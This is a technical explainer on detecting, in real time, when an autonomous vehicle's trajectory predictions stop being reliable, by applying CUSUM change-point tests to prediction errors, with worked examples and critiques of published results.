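# Detecting in real time when an autonomous vehicle's trajectory predictions stop being reliable, using change-point tests on prediction errors

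## What the monitor watches and what it has to decide

An autonomous vehicle drives by repeating a cycle many times a second. Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby road users and their positions. The predictor, usually a neural network trained on recorded traffic, uses the last few seconds of those positions, often together with a map, to forecast where the road users will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the forecast positions, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

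The predictor's accuracy depends on how closely the traffic around the vehicle resembles the recordings it was trained on. Researchers call traffic in-distribution (ID) if the training data covered that kind of traffic, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it did not. A monitor can detect a shift from ID to OOD during a drive by scoring each past forecast against what the road user then did and watching the scores for a lasting change. It doesn't need access to the predictor's internals, but it does need a rule for telling a lasting change from an occasional bad forecast.

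### From a wrong forecast to the brakes

Guo and Su (2025) point out in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that planners act on predicted trajectories, not on the raw scene. A frame-by-frame check for unusual camera images can therefore pass every frame while the planner uses a bad prediction.

A wrong forecast can make the planner brake or swerve unnecessarily for a neighbouring car that is going elsewhere, or react late to a move that the forecast left out. The error also affects later safety mechanisms, including two named by Guo and Su (2026) in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. It can invalidate a control barrier function, which is a mathematical condition that keeps the vehicle within a set of safe states. It can also affect model predictive control, which solves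 an optimisation problem over the next few seconds at every step, by leaving that problem without any solution that meets its constraints.

This line of work started with a case described in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024). A car near the autonomous vehicle moves slightly off its usual path because debris has fallen from the vehicle ahead of it. The predictor extrapolates this small sideways movement into a lane change in front of the autonomous vehicle. The planner then brakes hard, and a driver following behind may hit the autonomous vehicle, even though no sensor failed and the other car did nothing dangerous.

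### Why a plausible forecast can be wrong

The forecast in the debris case is a smooth, drivable lane change. It looks plausible on its own, but its accuracy depends on what the other driver does next. A network trained on thousands of lane changes can keep predicting well-formed lane changes even when a driver ahead moves sideways for another reason.

Guo and colleagues call OOD scenes deceptive when the neighbouring vehicles' motion stays within normal variation, so that a human observer would struggle to pick them out. Sudden acceleration or a quick move across several lanes is easier to detect. In Guo and Su's 2026 experiments, shifts averaging half a metre, in lanes about 3.5 metres wide, more than doubled the average prediction error. They call such failures silent because the predictor's uncertainty estimate does not rise as its accuracy falls. Methods that estimate uncertainty are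 calibrated on the assumption that the training data represent operating conditions, which is no longer true in these scenes.

The monitor therefore watches prediction errors and treats traffic as out-of-distribution (OOD) only when those errors change. This definition is narrower than the everyday one. An unfamiliar roundabout that the predictor handles well raises no alarm, and arguably should not. A snow-covered junction, an example from Guo and Su, changes road grip, visibility and other drivers' behaviour at once. The monitor registers only the combined effect on the errors, so it cannot identify which of these changes caused it.

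The response to an alarm is a separate matter. Guo and colleagues envisage handing control back to a human driver, while Guo and Su (2025) describe the planner falling back to safe behaviour. Late alarms and needless ones are harmful in both cases.

### The decision problem

Let $e_1, e_2, \dots$ be the prediction errors. There is one number per time step, the distance between a forecast trajectory and the one later observed. In ID traffic the errors follow their usual distribution $f$. From some unknown step $\nu$, the onset, they follow a different distribution $g$:

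$$e_t \sim f \ \text{ for } t < \nu, \qquad e_t \sim g \ \text{ for } t \ge \nu .$$

If no change ever occurs, $\nu = \infty$. (Readers who turn to the papers will meet other letters. The onset is $\gamma$ in the 2024 and 2025 papers and $\tau^*$ in the 2026 one, where $\gamma$ stands for the limit on false alarms.)

After each new prediction error, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for the next error. Its decision rule determines an alarm time $\tau$, which must be a stopping time, meaning that whether $\tau = n$ may depend only on the first $n$ observations (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, in the survey chapter *Quickest Change Detection*). The monitor therefore can't use later errors to decide whether to raise an alarm now. An engineer with the log of the whole drive could find far more easily when the predictions became unreliable, but only long after the vehicle needed the alarm.

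An alarm with $\tau < \nu$ is a false alarm, and one with $\tau \ge \nu$ is a detection. Guo and colleagues count the detection delay as $\tau - \nu + 1$ steps, so an alarm on the onset step has a delay of one. In their 2026 paper, Guo and Su use $\tau - \nu$ instead.

Since the delay varies from drive to drive, a designer needs one figure to judge a rule by. The usual choice is the worst-case average detection delay (WADD):

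$$\text{WADD}(\tau) = \sup_{\nu \ge 1}\ \text{ess sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\tau-\nu+1)^+ \mid e_1,\dots,e_{\nu-1}\big].$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the average when the onset falls at step $\nu$, given the errors seen before it. The essential supremum ("ess sup") then takes the worst case over those earlier errors, ignoring sequences with probability zero, and the supremum takes the worst case over onset times. Averaging over onset times instead would require the probability of each one, which nobody knows for falling debris.

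False alarms need a different measure. If the onset is simply unknown, with no probability attached to it, then the probability of an alarm before the onset is not well defined, as Veeravalli and Banerjee explain. The field uses the mean time to false alarm (MTFA), which is the mean number of steps until an alarm when no change ever occurs, and its reciprocal, the false alarm rate:

$$\text{MTFA}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau], \qquad \text{FAR}(\tau) = 1/\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau].$$

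A false alarm rate of 0.01 means one false alarm per hundred steps of normal traffic on average. This is different from the proportion of alarms that are false, which also depends on how often real changes occur.

The designer sets the smallest acceptable MTFA, then looks for the rule with the lowest WADD among those that meet it. Both measures are needed because a rule that always fires at the first step has the shortest possible delay but an MTFA of one step, and a rule that never fires raises no false alarms but detects nothing.

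This set-up assumes that once the errors switch to $g$ they stay there, so a late alarm still counts as a detection. That fits the debris case badly, because a swerve around debris may be over within seconds. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the usual criteria may not be appropriate when a change lasts only a limited time and an alarm after its end is as bad as none. The assumption suits snow much better, since snow lasts for the rest of the drive.

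### Ten steps of errors

Suppose a monitor receives these ten errors, in metres, and that the onset, unknown to it, is at step 7.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The error at step 3 is the largest of the ten, but it doesn't show that the predictions have become unreliable. A driver may have changed their mind. A limit on single errors can't catch the change without first raising a false alarm at step 3, because the errors from step 7 onwards are all smaller. None of those later errors is remarkable on its own, so the monitor has to detect that they stay high.

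So the monitor has to wait for confirmation, firing only after several errors in a row above 1.2 metres. If it needs two, it does not fire at step 3 but fires at step 8, with a delay of two steps. If it needs three, it fires at step 9, and if four, at step 10. During the delay, the planner uses unreliable forecasts. The actual delay is longer, because the monitor cannot score a forecast until the road user has had time to move.

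We can calculate how each extra confirmation changes the two measures by assuming that 5% of errors exceed 1.2 metres in normal traffic, that 90% do so after the onset, and that errors are independent of one another. Both measures then follow from the standard formula for the waiting time until a run. In the worst case, the last error before the change is small, so the count is at zero when the change comes.

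| Errors above 1.2 m required in a row | MTFA (steps) | WADD (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 3.7 |

Each further confirmation adds between one and one and a half steps of delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by about twenty. This is why sequential tests can detect changes quickly with few false alarms. The tradeoff is worse in real traffic. Guo and Su found that high errors in normal traffic tend to persist over several steps, so runs of them occur more often than they would if errors were independent.

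The run rule also discards useful information. One small error after the onset resets its count to zero, and it treats an error of 1.3 metres the same as one of 5 metres. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which all three papers by the Northeastern group build on, instead keeps a running total of the evidence, so a small error lowers the total without necessarily resetting it to zero.

### Where the method comes from

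The problem began in factories, where Walter Shewhart's control charts plotted measurements from a production line and signalled a fault as soon as one fell outside set limits. This is the single-error rule from the example above. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that it can be unacceptably slow to detect small changes because it ignores past measurements. E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (*Biometrika*, 1954). According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a tribute to the statistician T. L. Lai, Page judged it by two average run lengths, the mean time to a false alarm and the mean time to detection when the change is present from the start. He wanted a scheme that worked well and was easy for inspectors to use, and he did not set out to prove it optimal.

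Proofs of optimality took another three decades. Albert Shiryaev solved the version in which the onset is random with a known distribution. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, dropped that requirement and introduced the worst-case delay defined above. He showed that the ratio of the delay of Page's test to the best possible delay approaches 1 as the required MTFA grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the test is exactly optimal at any required MTFA. Both results assume independent errors and known distributions $f$ and $g$. In 1998 Lai extended Lorden's result to dependent observations under regularity conditions, which matters here because successive prediction errors are far from independent. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure of delay, which takes the worst case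 over the onset time but not over the errors before it.

Engineers also monitored prediction errors long before anyone applied these tests to trajectory predictors. In fault detection, they usually monitor the residual, the gap between what a model of a machine predicts and what the machine's sensors measure. A lasting change in the residuals points to a fault. Target trackers similarly compare an aircraft's predicted position with the next radar return. Veeravalli and Banerjee list machine monitoring, surveillance and navigation among the uses of quickest change detection. In trajectory prediction, a neural network that forecasts traffic replaces the machine model, but a change in its errors need not mean that anything is broken.

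Tongfei Guo, Taposh Banerjee, Rui Liu and Lili Su made that substitution in September 2024. Guo and Su work at Northeastern University, and Banerjee co-wrote the 2012 survey chapter. The four claim to be the first to apply quickest change detection to OOD detection on several real-world trajectory datasets. Their paper appeared in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* in March 2026. Guo, Banerjee and Su presented a shorter version under the same title at a 2026 workshop on trustworthy agentic AI. Guo and Su alone wrote the two follow-up papers. The first, from September 2025, adapts the test to traffic in which normal errors alternate between a low and a high level. The second, from March 2026, models that alternation explicitly and replaces the likelihood ratio with a distance between samples that needs no assumed form for $g$.

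## Building the error signal: which error, which road user, and when it can be known

A sequential test needs one number per time step, but a forecast is a path, and a dozen road users may be in view. The designer must choose how to reduce a path to a number and whose path to score. These choices also determine how long the monitor waits, because it can't fully score a three-second forecast until the three seconds have passed.

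### Three ways to score a forecast

Suppose that at step $t$ the predictor forecasts a car's next $L$ positions, $\hat p_{t+1}, \dots, \hat p_{t+L}$, and that the car then drives through $p_{t+1}, \dots, p_{t+L}$. The number $L$ is the prediction horizon in steps. Let $d_\ell = \lVert \hat p_{t+\ell} - p_{t+\ell} \rVert$ be the distance between the forecast and observed positions $\ell$ steps ahead. In their 2026 paper, Guo and Su define average displacement error (ADE), final displacement error (FDE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) as follows:

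$$\text{ADE}_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell, \qquad \text{FDE}_t = d_L, \qquad \text{RMSE}_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell^2}.$$

Here are three invented forecasts with a horizon of six steps, with all distances in metres.

| Forecast | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ | $d_4$ | $d_5$ | $d_6$ | ADE | FDE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts away from the car | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.25 |
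| Stays one metre off | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misses a swerve and return | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.18 |

All three forecasts are off by a metre on average, so they have the same ADE. The first has a high FDE because its error keeps growing, as happens when the predictor forecasts a lane change that doesn't occur. The third has an FDE close to zero because the car has returned to its lane by the last step. The RMSE gives more weight to large distances. Its square equals the square of the ADE plus the variance of the distances within the forecast, so it is never smaller than the ADE.

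Figures published by Guo and colleagues break that rule. For GRIP++, a graph-based neural network, they report an average ADE of 4.35 metres and an average RMSE of 1.23 metres in normal traffic on NGSIM, a collection of vehicle tracks from two American highways. Their RMSE is also below their ADE on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Their FDE formula divides by the number of steps, unlike the usual definition. The 2026 formulas are a better starting point for reproducing the work, and the 2024 RMSE results call for caution.

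None of the three scores accounts for direction. A car two metres further along its own lane than forecast gets the same score as one two metres to the side, possibly in the autonomous vehicle's path. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) designed small changes to a car's path that would mislead a predictor. To capture direction, they added scores for the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear, each calculated by projecting the error onto that direction. They judged that an average deviation of half a lane, about 1.85 metres, is likely to affect the autonomous vehicle's behaviour. A monitor could use the sideways deviation in the same way, but it would then be slower to detect a car that brakes unexpectedly.

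Many predictors output several candidate paths with a probability for each. Entrants to Waymo's interaction prediction challenge, for example, may submit up to six joint forecasts for a pair of road users. The monitor therefore needs a rule for which path to score. Zhang and colleagues scored the most probable one. Scoring whichever path turned out closest to the true one would give smaller errors, but it would hide a dangerous failure in which the predictor gave that path a probability of 2% and the planner ignored it.

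### Metres or logarithms

Both follow-up papers plot the logarithm of the ADE. Most errors are small and a few are very large, and the logarithm spreads out the small ones and compresses the large ones. It turns equal ratios into equal differences, so a rise from 0.5 to 1 metre adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm, as does a rise from 2 to 4 metres. This is convenient when OOD traffic multiplies errors instead of adding a fixed amount. Multiplying every error by 2.5, roughly the average increase in the 2026 experiments, would add about 0.9 to each logarithm.

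A bell curve also suits the logarithm of the error better than the error in metres, because it gives some probability to negative values, which a logarithm can take but a distance cannot. The drawback is that an almost perfect forecast for a parked car looks like an extreme value, since the natural logarithm of a one-centimetre error (0.01 m) is −4.6. A designer can prevent this by setting a floor, for instance by counting every error below ten centimetres as ten centimetres.

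Changing the scale does not change the test result if both distributions are converted correctly, because CUSUM uses only the ratio of how probable each error is under $g$ and under $f$, and that ratio stays the same. Mixing scales causes mistakes, because a shift of 1 means an extra metre on the raw scale but an error 2.7 times as large on the log scale. Guo and Su (2025) describe $f$ as covering only non-negative values, but they plot the fitted distribution against log errors, which are negative for any error below one metre.

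### How late each error arrives

The observation lag is the time between making a forecast and having seen enough of the future to score it. For a full-horizon score, the lag in seconds is the number of steps in the horizon divided by the sampling rate in steps per second. Guo and colleagues list their horizons in steps but don't give sampling rates, so calculating the lag requires rates from another source.

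nuScenes has two annotated frames per second, according to the documentation of py123d, a software package that converts driving datasets. For NGSIM, the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) gives each vehicle's position every tenth of a second. At that rate, the 25 steps that Zhang and colleagues use would last only 2.5 seconds, but they list NGSIM at five frames per second, half the recorded rate, which makes the horizon 5 seconds. They list ApolloScape, a dataset of dense urban traffic in Beijing, at two frames per second.

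| Dataset | History (steps) | Horizon (steps) | Steps per second | Observation lag | First score for a new road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 s | after about 6 s |
| nuScenes | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 s | after about 8 s |
| NGSIM | 15 | 25 | 5 | 5 s | after about 8 s |

The values in the last column exceed the lag because the predictor first needs a few seconds of history. Longer horizons lengthen the wait. Forecasts in the Waymo challenge cover eight seconds, so a full-horizon error would be available only eight seconds after the forecast.

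Take ApolloScape, with steps of half a second, and suppose that a neighbouring car starts to behave differently at step 20.

| Forecast made at step | Positions covered | Positions showing the new behaviour | Full score available at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14–19 | 0 of 6 | 19 |
| 14 | 15–20 | 1 of 6 | 20 |
| 17 | 18–23 | 4 of 6 | 23 |
| 19 | 20–25 | 6 of 6 | 25 |
| 20 | 21–26 | 6 of 6 | 26 |

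How soon the errors rise depends on what goes wrong. If the car swerves sharply at step 20, earlier forecasts will have missed the swerve, so the ADE begins to rise at once. From step 25, two and a half seconds later, it reflects only the new behaviour. In the debris case, earlier forecasts are barely wrong. The serious mistake is the false lane change, which the predictor forecasts at step 20 at the earliest, and that forecast can't be fully scored until step 26, three seconds later. On nuScenes the wait would be six seconds.

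Guo and Su (2025) wrote that their method needs no ground-truth labels. That is correct in the sense that nobody has to annotate anything during the drive, because the vehicle's own tracking software records where the predicted car went. But the monitor needs that record, which is the ground truth for the forecast.

They also wrote that the method adds only one time step to the inherent detection delay. This can be true only of the calculation once an error is available. Their algorithm starts each step by computing the current prediction error, but they define the ADE over the whole horizon, so the error of a forecast made now can't be computed for another 6, 12 or 25 steps. A one-step lag would require scoring only the first forecast position. The published delays count errors received after the change, so a designer has to add the observation lag to them.

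### Shortening the lag

The simplest way to shorten the lag is to score only the first few steps of each forecast. Scoring two of the six ApolloScape steps cuts it from three seconds to one. But this also weakens the signal, since errors usually grow along the path. Over its first three steps, the drifting forecast in the first table has an ADE of 0.33 metres instead of 1.00. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues altered the traffic, the FDE rose by a larger factor than the ADE in all six combinations of predictor and dataset. With GRIP++ on ApolloScape, the FDE roughly quadrupled, from 2.11 to 8.73 metres, while the ADE rose by a factor of about two and a half.

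One-step errors, which have the shortest horizon, are good for detecting faults in tracking but of little use for judging the distant part of the forecast that the planner relies on. A car's momentum nearly fixes its next position, so even a poor predictor gets it right. Suppose a car starts to accelerate sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared and the predictor misses it. After $T$ seconds the forecast is wrong by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times T^2$ metres, which is 2.5 millimetres after a tenth of a second, 6 centimetres after half a second and 2.25 metres after three seconds. The first two errors are too small to distinguish from the noise in the vehicle's position measurements.

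The monitor can also use the newest position without giving up the long horizon. In the example, six earlier forecasts, made at steps 14 to 19, had predicted the car's position at step 20. The monitor can average the distances between those six predictions and the observed position. A sharp swerve then affects all six distances at once. The gain is smaller in the debris case, because the bad forecasts begin only at step 20 and enter the average one at a time until step 26.

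All three papers by the Northeastern group define their errors over the whole horizon. A designer who scores errors over a shorter span has to refit the error distributions and measure the detection delays again, because the published figures don't apply.

### Successive errors share most of their evidence

The predictor makes a new forecast at every step, so consecutive forecasts overlap almost entirely. They share five of their six positions on ApolloScape, 11 of 12 on nuScenes and 24 of 25 on NGSIM. One unexpected position therefore affects many errors. On ApolloScape, if a car is six metres from where every forecast placed it at a single step, six successive ADE values each go up by a metre.

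A simplified model shows how strong the resulting correlation can be. Suppose the distance at each observed position is independent of the others and does not depend on which forecast the monitor uses. The ADE is then a moving average, and two successive errors have a correlation of $1 - 1/L$, or 0.83, 0.92 and 0.96 on the three datasets. The average of a long run of $N$ errors is only as precise as the average of $N/L$ independent errors. In real traffic, changes in the forecasts from step to step weaken the correlation, but long spells of difficult traffic strengthen it.

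The effect on false alarms can be severe. The run rule in the earlier example fired after three errors in a row above 1.2 metres, and with independent errors it had an MTFA of 8,420 steps. Suppose that 5% of normal errors still exceed the limit but now occur in bouts of six. A bout then begins about once every 120 steps and sets off the rule each time, so the MTFA falls to about 120 steps.

Keeping only every $L$-th forecast removes the overlap, but the monitor receives just one error every three seconds on ApolloScape and one every six seconds on nuScenes. It is usually better to keep all the errors and tune the test on recorded streams in their original order, so that the false-alarm measurement accounts for the correlation between errors.

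Overlapping forecasts also spread the change in the errors over several steps, whereas the model in the previous section assumes that the errors switch from $f$ to $g$ between one step and the next. In the ApolloScape timeline, the five forecasts made at steps 14 to 18 cover both old and new behaviour, so their errors follow neither distribution. There are 11 such mixed errors on nuScenes and 24 on NGSIM. The FDE avoids the mixture because it uses a single position, but it can still be small at first because a car that has just begun to swerve hasn't moved far.

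### One road user or many

The three papers score one target vehicle, chosen arbitrarily from those nearby. This produces the single stream of errors that the theory requires, but a real drive does not automatically provide one. The Federal Highway Administration recorded about 640 metres of US 101 and about 500 metres of Interstate 80. A car travelling at 15 metres per second crosses the longer section in about 43 seconds. Scoring starts after eight seconds and produces five errors per second, so the car contributes about 175 errors.

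Longer streams have to join errors from different vehicles. In one of Guo and colleagues' ApolloScape examples, the change comes at step 490, which would be just over four minutes into a single car's track, far longer than most neighbours stay in view. Guo and Su (2026) also estimate that errors in pedestrian-heavy ApolloScape scenes switch between low and high at about nine steps in ten, which is unlikely if the errors come from overlapping forecasts for one road user. If the published streams do join separate scenes, their errors are less correlated than those in an on-board monitor's stream would be, and their false-alarm figures may be too favourable.

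On the road, a vehicle's monitor could track prediction errors for the neighbour that matters most to the vehicle's plan, such as the car ahead or one about to merge. It would miss prediction failures for other road users. After each change of target, it would also have to wait to collect enough motion history for a prediction, and then for the prediction horizon to pass before it could compute the error. The monitor could avoid this wait by scoring several neighbours in the background and switching to one whose errors it is already computing.

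Giving every road user a separate test covers more of the scene, but the false alarms add up. If 20 tests are independent and each has an MTFA of 10,000 steps, the first false alarm comes after about 500 steps on average, or roughly four minutes at two steps per second. Raising each test's threshold can restore the original false alarm rate, but it slows detection.

The alternative is to pool the errors into one score. An average over all neighbours is steadier than any single error and works well for snow, which affects everyone, but it can hide the effect of falling debris on a single car. If one car in ten goes from an error of 1 metre to 3, the average only rises from 1 metre to 1.2. The largest error in the scene would reveal that change, but it also grows with the number of road users. If each road user has a 5% chance of an error above 1.2 metres, and the errors are independent, there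 is a 40% chance of at least one such error among ten road users, so a busy junction could trigger a false alarm. A designer who uses the largest error therefore needs a separate baseline distribution for each level of traffic.

All of this assumes that the vehicle can follow each road user for the whole horizon. If a car disappears behind a lorry, the monitor can't score the whole forecast. Dropping these forecasts biases the errors downwards if cars that turn off or vanish in dense traffic are harder to predict than those that stay in view. Scoring the observed part keeps some of the information, but the monitor must then compare that score with others over the same number of steps.

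A swapped track is worse. If the tracking software exchanges the labels of two cars in neighbouring lanes, the recorded path jumps sideways by about 3.5 metres. The jump affects every forecast whose history or horizon contains it. On ApolloScape, that means 11 forecasts in succession, or five and a half seconds of suspect errors that look much like a real onset. The published experiments offer little guidance here because their tracks are cleaner than those a moving car records. People annotated the ApolloScape trajectories by hand, and the US 101 positions come from cameras on top of a 36-storey building.

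### Fitting the distribution of normal errors

The errors used to fit $f$ should come from drives that the predictor never trained on. A neural network usually fits its training recordings more closely than new ones. If $f$ comes from training errors, ordinary errors on the road will look too large. If $f$ and $g$ are equally wide bell curves, evidence for a change builds up in normal traffic once the average normal error on new drives is closer to the centre of $g$ than to the centre of $f$.

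Guo and Su do not consistently separate the data used to fit $f$ from the predictor's training data. In their 2025 paper, they define $f$ as the error distribution of the training dataset, but the fits they plot pool 500 test sequences. In their 2026 paper, they learn their model of normal errors from the predictor's training data. It is safer to divide the recordings into three groups, one for training the predictor, one for fitting $f$ and one for setting the threshold. Each drive has to stay within one group, because splitting by individual forecasts would put nearly identical errors from overlapping windows into different groups.

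An existing fit of $f$ can rarely be reused. On NGSIM in normal traffic, GRIP++ has an average ADE of 4.35 metres in the 2024 paper and 0.73 metres in the 2026 paper. The data preparation, training or scoring must have changed, and an $f$ fitted to one set of errors would be useless for the other.

Guo and colleagues model $f$ as a Gaussian mixture with two components:

$$f(e) = w_1\,\mathcal{N}(e \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + w_2\,\mathcal{N}(e \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2^2), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1 .$$

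Each $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights $w$ give each curve's share of the errors. The standard fitting method starts by guessing the two curves, then calculates the probability that each error came from each curve. It uses those probabilities to re-estimate the means, variances and weights, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the 2025 fits, the weight of the high-error curve ranges from 5.9% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 42.3% for FQA, an attention-based predictor, on ApolloScape. The mixture describes how often each size of error occurs but not the order of the errors, so it can't show whether large errors are scattered or come in long spells.

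The designer can check the fit by comparing mixtures of one, two and three components on the probability they assign to errors from drives left out of the fitting. A smooth curve over a histogram is only weak evidence of a good fit. The designer should also count how many of the left-out errors exceed the levels that, under $f$, would be exceeded 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 1,000. This count should be repeated for each type of road, because an $f$ that matches the pooled data may still be wrong for motorways and city centres separately.

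The tail of $f$ matters because the test reacts most strongly to errors that are nearly impossible under $f$. Suppose $f$ is Gaussian with mean 1 metre and standard deviation 0.3, and the OOD distribution is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6. For a single error of 3 metres, the logarithm of the probability ratio is about 20. In one illustration, Guo and colleagues raise the alarm when the running total reaches 7, so this error alone would trigger it. If $f$ also has a wide component with a weight of only 2%, a mean of 1.5 metres and a standard deviation of 1, the same error adds only about 4, and the monitor needs more evidence to raise the alarm.

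Estimating such a tail takes a lot of data. ApolloScape has about 50 minutes of annotated trajectories, or only about 1,000 separate three-second horizons. Each scene provides forecasts for many vehicles, but those vehicles share the same traffic, so an event that happens once in 1,000 horizons may appear once or not at all. Guo and Su left heavy-tailed mixture components to future work in 2025. A year later they tested their detectors on simulated errors with tails heavier than a bell curve's, but simulations can't measure how heavy the tail is on a real road.

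### Novelty and loss of accuracy

Even a well-fitted $f$ describes only how accurate the forecasts are, not whether the traffic is familiar. On an unfamiliar road that the predictor handles well, the monitor raises no alarm until after the first difficult manoeuvre, once the errors can be measured. A check on the scene itself might warn on arrival, but it could also raise many alarms in places where nothing goes wrong.

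Familiar traffic can produce the opposite result. Suppose the training data include many crowded crossings, but the predictor still makes large errors there because pedestrians stop, turn back and step out between cars. If crossings supplied a twentieth of the errors used to fit $f$, a vehicle that spends ten minutes at one will produce a long run of high errors and probably an alarm. This is a false alarm by the definition of ID traffic, but the planner is still working with poor forecasts. Whether the planner should respond depends on how it already handles crossings. If it slows down and keeps its distance there, it may already allow for errors of that size.

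Errors can also change because driving has become easier. In a traffic jam almost nobody moves, so the forecasts are nearly perfect. This changes the error distribution, and a test for any difference from $f$ may raise an alarm, while a test for larger errors will not.

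## The CUSUM test and how to set its threshold

A designer can use recorded drives to estimate $f$, the distribution of prediction errors in normal operation, but rarely knows $g$, the distribution after predictions become unreliable. The classical theory assumes that both are known. Under that assumption, CUSUM can be derived in a few lines and its threshold has a simple formula.

### Turning errors into evidence

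For each error, the test computes the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\ell(e) = \ln \frac{g(e)}{f(e)} .$$

An error that is twice as probable under $g$ as under $f$ scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one that is half as probable scores about −0.69. If the errors are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the individual probabilities, so the sequence's score is the sum of the individual scores.

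The average score has a different sign before and after the onset. After it, the errors follow $g$, and the average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $g$ from $f$. Before it, the errors follow $f$, and the average is minus the divergence of $f$ from $g$:

$$\int g \ln\frac{g}{f} = \text{KL}(g,f), \qquad \int f \ln\frac{g}{f} = -\text{KL}(f,g).$$

Neither divergence can be negative. Because $\ln x \le x-1$, the average score in normal traffic is at most $\int f\,(g/f - 1) = \int g - \int f = 0$, and it equals zero only if $f$ and $g$ are the same. The same argument with $f$ and $g$ swapped shows that the average score after the onset is at least zero. If the two distributions differ, a running total of the scores therefore drifts down in normal traffic and up after the onset.

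The two drifts can differ a lot. In the earlier example of a single 3-metre error, $f$ and $g$ are bell curves, where $f$ has mean 1 metre and standard deviation 0.3, and $g$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6. With these curves, the total falls on average by 1.7 per step in normal traffic but climbs on average by 6.4 per step after the onset, because an error of 2 metres is very unlikely under the narrow $f$.

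CUSUM keeps the total from falling below zero and raises an alarm when it reaches the threshold $b$:

$$W_t = \max\big(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell(e_t)\big), \quad W_0 = 0, \qquad \tau = \min\{t : W_t \ge b\}.$$

Without the floor at zero, a long normal drive would push the total far below zero, and it would have to climb back before it could signal a change. The floor discards old evidence of normal traffic because that evidence doesn't help decide whether the traffic has changed since.

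Veeravalli and Banerjee also derive the same statistic by maximum likelihood. If the onset was at step $k$, the errors before $k$ follow $f$, just as they would with no change, so their probabilities cancel and the evidence for that onset is the sum of the scores from $k$ to now. $W_t$ is the largest of these sums over all possible $k$, or zero if they are all negative. The recursion finds this maximum without storing past errors, using one addition and one comparison per step.

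### Ten errors by hand

Let normal errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the onset move the mean to 1. The errors are in standardised units, the number of standard deviations above the normal mean, so they can be negative. The score simplifies to

$$\ell(e) = \frac{e^2 - (e-1)^2}{2} = e - 0.5,$$

and both divergences equal 0.5. The threshold is 4, and the onset is at step 5.

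| Step | Error | Score | Sum without floor | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes at step 10, on the sixth error since the change. By then, the last six errors are $e^{5.1}$, or about 160, times as probable under $g$ as under $f$. The small errors at steps 6 and 9 slow the CUSUM statistic's rise but do not cancel it.

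The sum without the floor has reached only 3.4 and would not have triggered the alarm. $W$ is higher because it measures the rise from the sum's lowest point, −1.7 at step 4. The last step at which $W$ was zero also estimates the onset, correctly in this case. After 1,000 normal steps, the sum without the floor would be near −500 and would need about 1,000 changed errors to get back to zero.

### What the threshold guarantees

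To keep the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, the designer can set $b = \ln(1/\alpha)$. Guo and colleagues state the result for their monitor as follows:

$$\text{FAR} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{WADD} = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\text{KL}(g,f)}\,\big(1+o(1)\big).$$

The term $o(1)$ is a relative correction that shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ does. The first formula is equivalent to an MTFA of at least $e^b$ steps. A threshold of 7 therefore guarantees an average of at least about 1,100 steps between false alarms.

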